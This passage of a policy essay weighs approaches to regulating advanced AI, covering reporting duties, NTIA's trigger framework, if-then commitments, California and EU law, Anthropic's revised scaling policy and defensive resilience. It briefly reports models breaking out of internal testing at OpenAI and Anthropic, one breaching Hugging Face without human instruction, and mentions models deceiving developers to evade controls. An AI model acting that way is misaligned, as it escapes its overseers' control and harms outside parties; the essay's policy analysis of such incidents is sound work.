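By a February 2025 count, the European Union had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place and another five partly in place. The United States had only one at the national level, an AI institute.

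Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the duties are too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That is true of large companies but is weak evidence about smaller ones. They also overlook open-weight developers, who can't monitor use. They limit the shutdown records to systems that the developer controls, but they make no such exception for reports on use.

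The other objection is that process rules will lead to harsher ones. The reply is that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This seems right, as long as the information is reliable. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Under most of the fifteen measures, the developer writes the documents, so the outside assessments and the government institute are probably worth more than the rest, because they give officials some way to check what the company tells them.

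There is a fair amount of agreement on duties of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, says that policymakers can help by getting advanced developers to report more. The article that Song co-wrote calls for strong evidence only for "highly committal policy". Even a16z would accept some disclosure. But Casado's threshold, taken literally, covers every rule on development, so it would forbid a duty to test models until somebody had shown the kind of risk that the tests are meant to look for.

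### The three problems behind rules on development

The case for going beyond information goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, conceded that models at the time did not appear to have abilities that seriously threatened public safety. Their proposals covered models that *could* have such abilities, because a developer has to take many of the precautions before it knows whether a model has them. They gave three reasons why rules for users would not be enough.

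The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes an "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it, but particular abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. After release, users find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to new tools, and it can then do things the developer never tested. A developer can therefore release a dangerous ability without knowing it.

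The "deployment safety problem" is that developers can't reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, partly because a request often looks the same whatever its purpose. For example, a model can use the same skill to write advertisements and propaganda.

The "proliferation problem" is that a model costs far less to run than to train, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. People may get access to a model's abilities because the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or another developer reproduces the abilities. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Reproducing a model from scratch takes longer. OpenFold, an openly available model, took about two years to match AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

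Anderljung and colleagues concluded that a law aimed at users in sensitive industries would miss criminals and hostile governments, who can obtain a model and ignore the law. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, which might include licences to release a model and possibly even to develop one. On open weights, they suggested that developers might hold back the most dangerous abilities until there is a safe way to release them, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it.

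Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied within weeks in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), arguing that licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail, or make matters worse by concentrating power in a few hands. In a 2024 passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, he compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm. If the law made such people liable, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools. He would regulate high-risk applications instead.

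The worry about power is serious, and the list of employers on the 2023 paper does nothing to allay it. But it is mainly an argument against licences and liability, and a much weaker one against requiring developers to test a model that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The comparison with a calculator also assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether developers know what their products can do. A calculator's developer does, but Anderljung and colleagues argue that the developer of an advanced model often doesn't.

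Still, unexpected abilities are a reason to test a model before release, which is a much weaker requirement than a licence to train one. Stricter rules are justified only if some danger begins before release.

### Danger before release

Anderljung and colleagues briefly mention the danger that a model could be stolen before its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones. The thief could remove the safeguards and would have no reputation or customers to protect. Some developers have promised to defend their weights against criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but others have made no public commitment. The best-equipped attackers may be able to get into AI data centres despite such defences.

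Theft is already a crime, so in one sense a use rule covers it, but a law against theft doesn't require a developer to secure its model. A company has a strong incentive to guard such a valuable asset, which defenders of the threshold would say makes a security law largely unnecessary. But that incentive reflects what the company would lose, and other people could lose a great deal more. The case for a security standard therefore doesn't depend on a model having already been stolen. The standard is also one of the easier development-stage rules to defend because it doesn't restrict anything the developer wants to do with its own model.

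The other danger comes from how developers use their own models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this use appeared to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must send the US regulator its trial plans and results before and during testing, when people know least about the risks. The comparison is imperfect because drug trials deliberately expose people to the drug, while internal tests of a model should expose nobody.

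In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, harming a company outside OpenAI. A rule on use applies only when a person misuses a model, and as far as anyone knows, no human had told these models to do it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models also got out of internal testing at Anthropic.

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the incident. The laws of California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require that harm, such as an injury, has already occurred. The other requires that a model deceived its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.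 Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident clearly met all of these conditions. They also object that nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies, without the information that a report is supposed to provide. Some of that information existed before the breach, as OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

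Supporters of the threshold reply that existing law lets victims sue a careless company, and the prospect of paying damages is a reason to be careful. That works when the harm is modest and the victim knows who caused it, but less well when the damage is more than the company could ever pay. Supporters also argue that this may have been an ordinary security failure. Jake Williams, a security researcher whom Kahn and Forlini quote, strongly suspects that OpenAI simply lost control of its testing lab. If so, the remedy is better security in testing, but a law requiring that would also regulate development.

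The world got its evidence with little harm this time, which advocates of waiting could also count as a success for their approach. But nothing about the situation guaranteed that the first such accident would be small.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Biologists once restricted their own research because of a danger that nobody had observed. In the early 1970s they were learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumours, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg postponed the next stage of his work because he couldn't be certain that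 he and his staff were safe.

In 1973 researchers put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the genes worked. By then scientists knew that they could give a bacterium new and possibly dangerous traits, but they did not know whether an altered bacterium would survive outside the laboratory or make anybody ill.

In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause. The pause was temporary and covered only the most dangerous experiments, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this work in the United States, to set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines. No law required anyone to comply, but everyone did, though some disliked the pause. *Asilomar Returns* recounts that the editor of *Science*, Philip Abelson, feared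 it would alarm the public and bring on restrictive rules, and that James Watson opposed any regulation even though he had signed the letter.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go on under strict guidelines. The NIH issued these in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the experiment, ranging from normal laboratory practice at the lowest level to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out at the highest. For some experiments, researchers also had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

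The NIH could amend the guidelines as researchers gained experience. Within a few years, that experience showed the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the limits. Meanwhile, federal, state and local legislators had proposed laws on the research, but none passed.

Those who favour acting early see the caution over recombinant DNA as a success. Scientists took a plausible danger seriously, lost a little time, and then learned under controlled conditions how much of the danger was real. Berg later suggested that the technology might owe much of its success to this early caution. Defenders of the threshold can point out that the feared harm never came, that the sceptics had been right about the risk, and that the precautions worked without a statute. If a law had passed in 1975, legislators might have taken much longer to loosen it than the NIH took to loosen its rules.

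The outcome doesn't strongly support either side. Nobody in 1974 could have known that the danger was minimal, so the pause may have been sensible even though it proved unnecessary. But researchers might have learned the same thing with ordinary precautions and no pause. The case does show that restrictions on research need not stop people from learning about a risk, and that they can impose a fairly small burden if they are narrow and temporary and somebody has the authority to relax them.

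It is unclear how well the gene-cloning precedent would carry over to AI. The NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that broke the guidelines, but no public body has similar power over the companies building advanced models. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how some people already saw commercial possibilities in gene cloning, but most of the researchers depended on public grants. A company can test a closed model behind increasingly strict barriers and relax them as it learns more, much as the biologists did with their bacteria. It can't do this with published weights, which have no equivalent of a strain that dies outside the laboratory.

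## The case for fixing the trigger in advance

Casado would start discussing whether to regulate development once someone has shown a new risk that nobody can contain. A third group would rather settle the question now by agreeing on a trigger, which is a finding named in advance that puts a stated response into effect.

Fixing the trigger in advance benefits people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who think such models are decades away give up little by agreeing to a response that may never come into force, while those who think they are close get the response ready in time. Neither group can easily change its standard of proof after seeing the results. But a trigger is useful only if a test can detect the capability, and if the people who agreed to the response still carry it out when it turns out to be expensive.

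### NTIA's three steps

President Biden asked NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of open-weight models, and NTIA (2024) responded on 30 July. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* sets out the three options it considered: the government could restrict the publication of weights, build its ability to monitor the risks and respond to them, or leave open models alone and perhaps promote them. NTIA chose the second option.

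According to NTIA's *Recommendations*, the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor showed "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future." An immediate ban would also have stopped some of the research that could settle the question.

Under the programme, officials would first collect evidence from their own research, outside research and audits of models. For each risk, they would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. They would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and weigh the added risk against the benefits. Finally, if the risk was large enough, they might forbid developers to publish certain weights, or leave the model alone and restrict something further downstream, such as the materials for a weapon.

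NTIA's *Appendix* works through an example in which a model helps somebody make a weapon. One indicator is how much training the person still needs, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The other is where the person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. If somebody with a specialised master's degree could succeed using a supplier that the law doesn't restrict, the agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the suppliers are already heavily regulated, the agency would take no action on the same model, and would consider restricting models only once a hobbyist or someone with a bachelor's degree could succeed. The right trigger therefore depends on how tightly a country controls the materials as well as on what the model can do.

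NTIA offered this only as an illustration, and even a finished version would not have been binding. When an indicator reached its threshold, the government was supposed to consider responding, and the agency could still decide to do nothing. That flexibility is sensible while the thresholds are guesses, but it postpones the argument about whether to act, which a trigger is meant to settle.

The choice of trigger also has legal consequences in the United States. Some courts have treated software code as speech, so a ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. NTIA thought a restriction based on a model's demonstrated capabilities, such as evading human control, would face fewer challenges than one based on what the model expresses.

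NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks, and the programme was never set up as NTIA proposed. The proposal relied on Biden's 2023 executive order to supply developers' test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The government's AI Safety Institute, which was to test leading models, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the government does not appear to have adopted a public set of thresholds and responses, and it apparently had none when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

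### Closed models as an early warning

The most useful idea in NTIA's report is the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, officials can see what open-weight models will be able to do while the only models with that ability are still on a company's servers. NTIA therefore wanted the government to measure the gap continually, for example by comparing how open and closed models perform on complex tasks.

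Fixing the trigger in advance is the best reply to the claim that evidence about open-weight models always comes too late. It might also satisfy Casado's demand for proof without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

But the warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to test the closed model, decide what to do and put the decision into force. A year would be ample for an agency that already had the power to delay a release, but far too short for a legislature that still had to draft a bill. The warning period is now a matter of months, so a government that wants to use it needs to have the law and the testers in place before the closed model appears.

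The government also needs to know what closed models can do. NTIA recommended that it encourage outside or official audits of certain closed models and require them where it had the authority, especially for models ahead of the best open ones. People who want to keep open weights legal therefore have a good reason to support testing duties for closed developers. Without those tests, officials would have to either restrict open models without knowing what they can do or find out only after release.

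### A trigger worked out in detail

Holden Karnofsky helped develop a similar idea for AI companies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) introduces it. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until those protections are in place.

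His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. It involves a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the line if its interactive advice gives that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

An ideal test would give such people basic equipment and the model, give a control group search engines and textbooks, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because the successful participants would have made and released a weapon. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks that are about as difficult but use a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans. These tasks are slow and expensive to run, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model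 that fails the easier tests almost certainly can't help someone make a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be able to.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. If a model guided an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon, the model might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky thinks developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Those who want a restriction would thus have to produce evidence only until a model passed such a test, after which any remaining doubt would count against the developer.

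Once a model crosses the line, the developer may offer it only in a way that reliably stops even a determined person from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Since tests are imprecise, the developer can leave a margin for error by acting when a model comes near the line.

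In Karnofsky's plan, the company decides at first, with its board involved and outside specialists trying to defeat its safeguards. Auditors would come next, followed by regulators once the companies had learned what works. In 2024 he thought regulation of this kind might be possible in about two years.

For open weights, the matching rule would bar developers from publishing a model with the dangerous ability, because users could remove the safeguards. Karnofsky stops short of endorsing this rule. He argues that open models have especially large benefits, so a risk could justify better security for closed models without justifying a ban on publishing weights.

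Karnofsky's criteria for choosing triggers are surprisingly close to Casado's threshold. The model must create a risk beyond those society already faces, and cheap protections must not be enough. Without costly protections, there must be a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. Fraud may well fail this standard, because banks would notice the early cases and improve their defences before the losses grew too large. Karnofsky's six candidates are two kinds of help with chemical or biological weapons, two hacking abilities, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. His main disagreement with Casado is about timing. Karnofsky would decide what counts as proof and prepare the response in advance, while Casado would leave both until someone presents the evidence.

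Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments don't suit every danger. They work best for a few large catastrophes that people can prevent. Harm that builds up through many small incidents is often too hard to foresee, and people may do better to react once they notice it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the EU

Legislators have mostly avoided writing dangerous abilities into law. SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, applied to models that needed more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its two main parts would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to avoid such harms. If developers failed to take reasonable care, the state's attorney general could have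 sued them for damages.

Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. OpenAI's o1-mini, released around the same time, supports his objection. It could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. NTIA had noticed the same problem with measuring size by parameter count. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better on several benchmarks than its earlier Llama 2 70B, which had nearly nine times as many parameters.

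Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the expert report that followed the veto, also led a 2025 article in *Science* on AI policy. He and his colleagues argued that evidence should shape policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith. Casper and colleagues make a similar case for process regulation.

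SB 53, which followed in 2025, instead lets large developers choose their own triggers. A large developer must publish a framework that explains what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it does when a model reaches them. It must follow the framework or face a fine, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change.

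The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which calls for them to define in advance what level of risk they would not accept.

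| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Which models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission |
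| Who sets the danger threshold | The developer, under a legal duty of care | The developer | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
| What officials can do | Sue for damages | Fine a developer that breaks the rules or its own framework | Impose fines, or order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The last power in the table is much less useful for open-weight models, because a recall won't reach existing copies.

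All of these laws use computing power to decide which models they cover, and none lists a dangerous ability that automatically stops a release. Using computing power is probably wise for a duty to test, since officials need to know whom the duty covers before they have any test results. But the laws still leave the most important part of the trigger, the point at which a developer must hold a model back, mostly to the developer.

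### Regulating the company instead of the model

The company-based law that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, according to their sample wording. They argue that spending is easier to count than computing power. It is not obvious, for example, whether a developer should count the computation it uses to generate training data, or the computation it wastes on a failed training run. They also argue that legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often.

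Their more fundamental reason is that if a law applies only once a model proves dangerous, a developer can avoid the law by not looking for the danger. A company that already has duties because of its size gains less by staying ignorant. It would have to report regularly on new abilities in all its models, including those it is still training or has merely stored. These reports could also cover dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

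One objection is that companies would split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

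That is a large gap for open-weight models, because a cheaper developer can publish an ability some months after the leaders have it. The runway those months provide fills part of the gap. A spending threshold could determine which companies have to look for dangerous abilities, and a finding at one of them could then trigger a rule on publishing weights that covers everybody. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose this combination, but they accept that a trigger based on clearly dangerous abilities might be reasonable if legislators draft it cautiously. The combination would spare small companies routine duties without exempting their most dangerous releases, though it would give US officials no power over foreign developers.

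### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

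One of the triggers more or less worked. Anthropic was one of the developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. It introduced stricter security and filters that May, and its policy had given staff a reason to build these safeguards in advance. This is decent evidence that a company will carry out a response when the burden is manageable.

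Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before anyone could test it, when it released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, protecting weights against theft by the most capable states used to be one of its own commitments and is now a recommendation for the industry.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments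 to act, but this uncertainty weakened its case, and politicians had become more interested in growth and competition. Another reason was that some of the later safeguards were beyond what one company could manage.

The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds the argument that if one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it has yet to match them. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would hurt the company most.

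People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which covered only an extreme emergency in the first version. The second version allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which doesn't require ironclad commitments. A commenter in the discussion of it on the forum LessWrong had understood the policy to be binding, after Anthropic employees said so more than a dozen times. Another comment there objects that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

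That objection seems right. A promise that is embarrassing to break is worth something, but other people can rely very little on a trigger that the company can cancel when it is about to take effect. Williams and Freund point to a subtler problem, which Anthropic also acknowledged. Crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that a law would create the same incentive.

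A company can follow its triggers and still miss a danger they don't cover. Version 3.0 also removed the policy's references to hacking, which the previous version had listed only as an ability to keep assessing. Mythos, which has powerful hacking abilities, followed in April.

A legal trigger could bind competitors in the same country at the same time, and a company couldn't repeal it, but it wouldn't make an ambiguous test any clearer. Legislators would have to decide who bears the burden of proof when a model falls between "probably safe" and "probably dangerous". If developers must show that a model is safe, they may have to hold back many harmless ones. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, the biology example suggests that the next model may arrive before the government can do so.

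The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause AI because models have now met or nearly met all the conditions that people in 2020 would have set for a pause. These imagined conditions include a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. But people in 2020 might have chosen badly, and a law based on their guesses might have stopped development when the models were not very dangerous. A good trigger therefore has to name a level of ability closely connected to harm, which is why Karnofsky pays attention to tests. It also needs a review date, so that somebody has to defend or change the threshold before a model reaches it.

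### Government power to block, and the charge of regulatory capture

If companies can't keep expensive promises alone, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, want the law to impose them. Williams and Freund made this point in March 2026 and thought the company was doing too little about it. By June, Anthropic was asking for much more. Amodei wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency laws such as SB 53. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

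Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to test whether their models could help with hacking or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from seeking out a lenient one. Congress could override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict.

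OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the main difference is that the government could block a release under Anthropic's plan, whereas OpenAI's evaluator could not. This matters most for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled after release, even if the evaluator publishes a warning.

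In November Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training as well. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. These rules apply to development, so the case for them rests on what a model could do inside the company, particularly if it speeds up the creation of its successor before anyone has understood it. A fixed wait would not require officials to prove that a particular model is dangerous, but they would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a developer could dispute that as easily as any other threshold.

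Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Critics who want regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that no rules are needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay on slowing down, agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

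The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Evaluators and regular reports are fixed costs, which favour large companies unless the law exempts smaller ones. A power to block releases could hurt developers of open-weight models, who compete with Anthropic, if officials used it against models simply because they were cheap and popular. The wait before using a new model for research would first delay whichever company was ahead. That would disadvantage Anthropic, although a delay that later applied to its rivals could also preserve its lead.

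This shows that companies shouldn't choose the thresholds or judge whether their own models have reached them, though it doesn't show that the triggers are wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's plan lacked most of what it needed, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions able to assess models, and that much of this work falls to policymakers. A government that wants a trigger it can trust will have to pay for its own testers and set the thresholds before the companies' lobbyists know which models will cross them.

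## The case for strengthening defences, and whether limits on models can be enforced

A trigger is useful only if the response it brings into force works. A fourth group argues that limits on models would mostly fail, even if somebody proved that a model was dangerous and that nobody could contain it. They argue that society would do better to protect whatever an attacker might target.

### What a government would do instead of limiting models

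In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for "resilience", which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. They prefer this to "nonproliferation", their term for any attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, including licences to build models, export controls and bans on open weights.

The case for strengthening defences starts from how little information a model has about its user. To break into a company, a criminal might use AI to read employees' social media pages, choose a target and write that person a convincing email. None of these tasks is malicious on its own. A model has no way to distinguish the criminal's request for an email from a marketing department's, so a model trained to refuse will either block honest users or miss the criminal. An email filter, a browser that warns about fake websites and a well-trained employee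 can stop the attack whichever model the criminal used.

Anderljung and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in 2023 but concluded nearly the opposite, that the law should control advanced models because their refusals are unreliable. The better conclusion probably depends on the ability. Almost every business writes persuasive emails, but very few people have a legitimate need for advice on making a virus more contagious, so the public would lose much less from limits on that advice than from limits on persuasive writing.

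Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions can make society more fragile. If a few companies supply the models behind most software, one flaw can affect everybody, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on restricting access to a model also has few other defences if the model leaks.

They want the government to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require some transparency from developers, collect reports of harm and help software maintainers adopt AI for defence. They expect these policies to help however powerful AI becomes. They also recommend promoting open models, though more cautiously, because this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds AI-assisted test attacks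 on schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls for much the same defences but doesn't present them as a substitute for limits. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. To protect a power grid, for example, governments could deter attackers by agreeing to pursue them across borders, use AI to find and repair flaws so that fewer attacks succeed, and limit the damage by giving hospitals backup power and practising how to restart the grid.

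Falling costs are one of Bernardi and colleagues' main reasons. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of ability will therefore cover more and more people, someday perhaps including individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable. They think a rule that covers only the leading models might remain workable for longer.

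They recommend that governments fund independent measurement of AI's abilities, set up incident reporting, criminalise some harmful uses, encourage companies to give defenders access to AI, and coordinate testing with other countries. But they also recommend that companies release advanced models in stages, to give society more time to adapt. Their senior author, Markus Anderljung, led the 2023 paper in favour of rules on advanced models, so a person can evidently support both approaches.

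### How far defence can go alone

The history of software security is fairly encouraging for defenders. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone can download these tools. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. On the early internet, though, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that many schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended.

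They also explain why the US government has done so little to build resilience. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many separate organisations to improve their security, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This admission weakens their argument, because comparing a leaky restriction with a well-run defence programme is unfair if the same government would have to run both.

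Some targets are also harder to defend than software. In a July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Amodei worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He gives Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines, as an example of the best case. Kapoor and Narayanan would defend earlier, when the attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, but that works only if the materials are hard to get.

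However slow the defences are, a limit that nobody can enforce won't make up for them.

### Chinese models and Beijing's intentions

An American limit on publishing weights would bind American developers, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says China currently dominates open-weight AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Casado already complains that American startups build on Chinese models, and an essay in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards them too. The limit would then change whose models people use without making a dangerous ability much harder to obtain.

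The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the risk of releasing Kimi K3 unacceptable. But officials have been thinking about future models. On 7 July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that the possible controls covered both closed and open models. Lena Park of Forkast describes a proposed system of tiers in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the government could bar the most sensitive models from release overseas.

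Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported a version in which foreigners could still use the best Chinese models online but could no longer download their weights, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

Between the two reports, President Xi Jinping gave a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai that appeared to contradict them. He said that "we must encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to keep publishing model weights. But he also called for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Publishing weights wins China users and goodwill, and it suits companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. However, models that are good at hacking could also threaten China. Trivium China's *Beijing considers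 limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing has watched Washington control access to models such as Mythos and wants a similar power.

Opponents of an American limit say that China will publish its models anyway. It has so far, but Beijing has apparently not settled its policy. China might restrict downloads for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as keeping valuable technology at home, and this would affect foreign criminals in much the same way as a safety restriction.

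### What US export controls can reach

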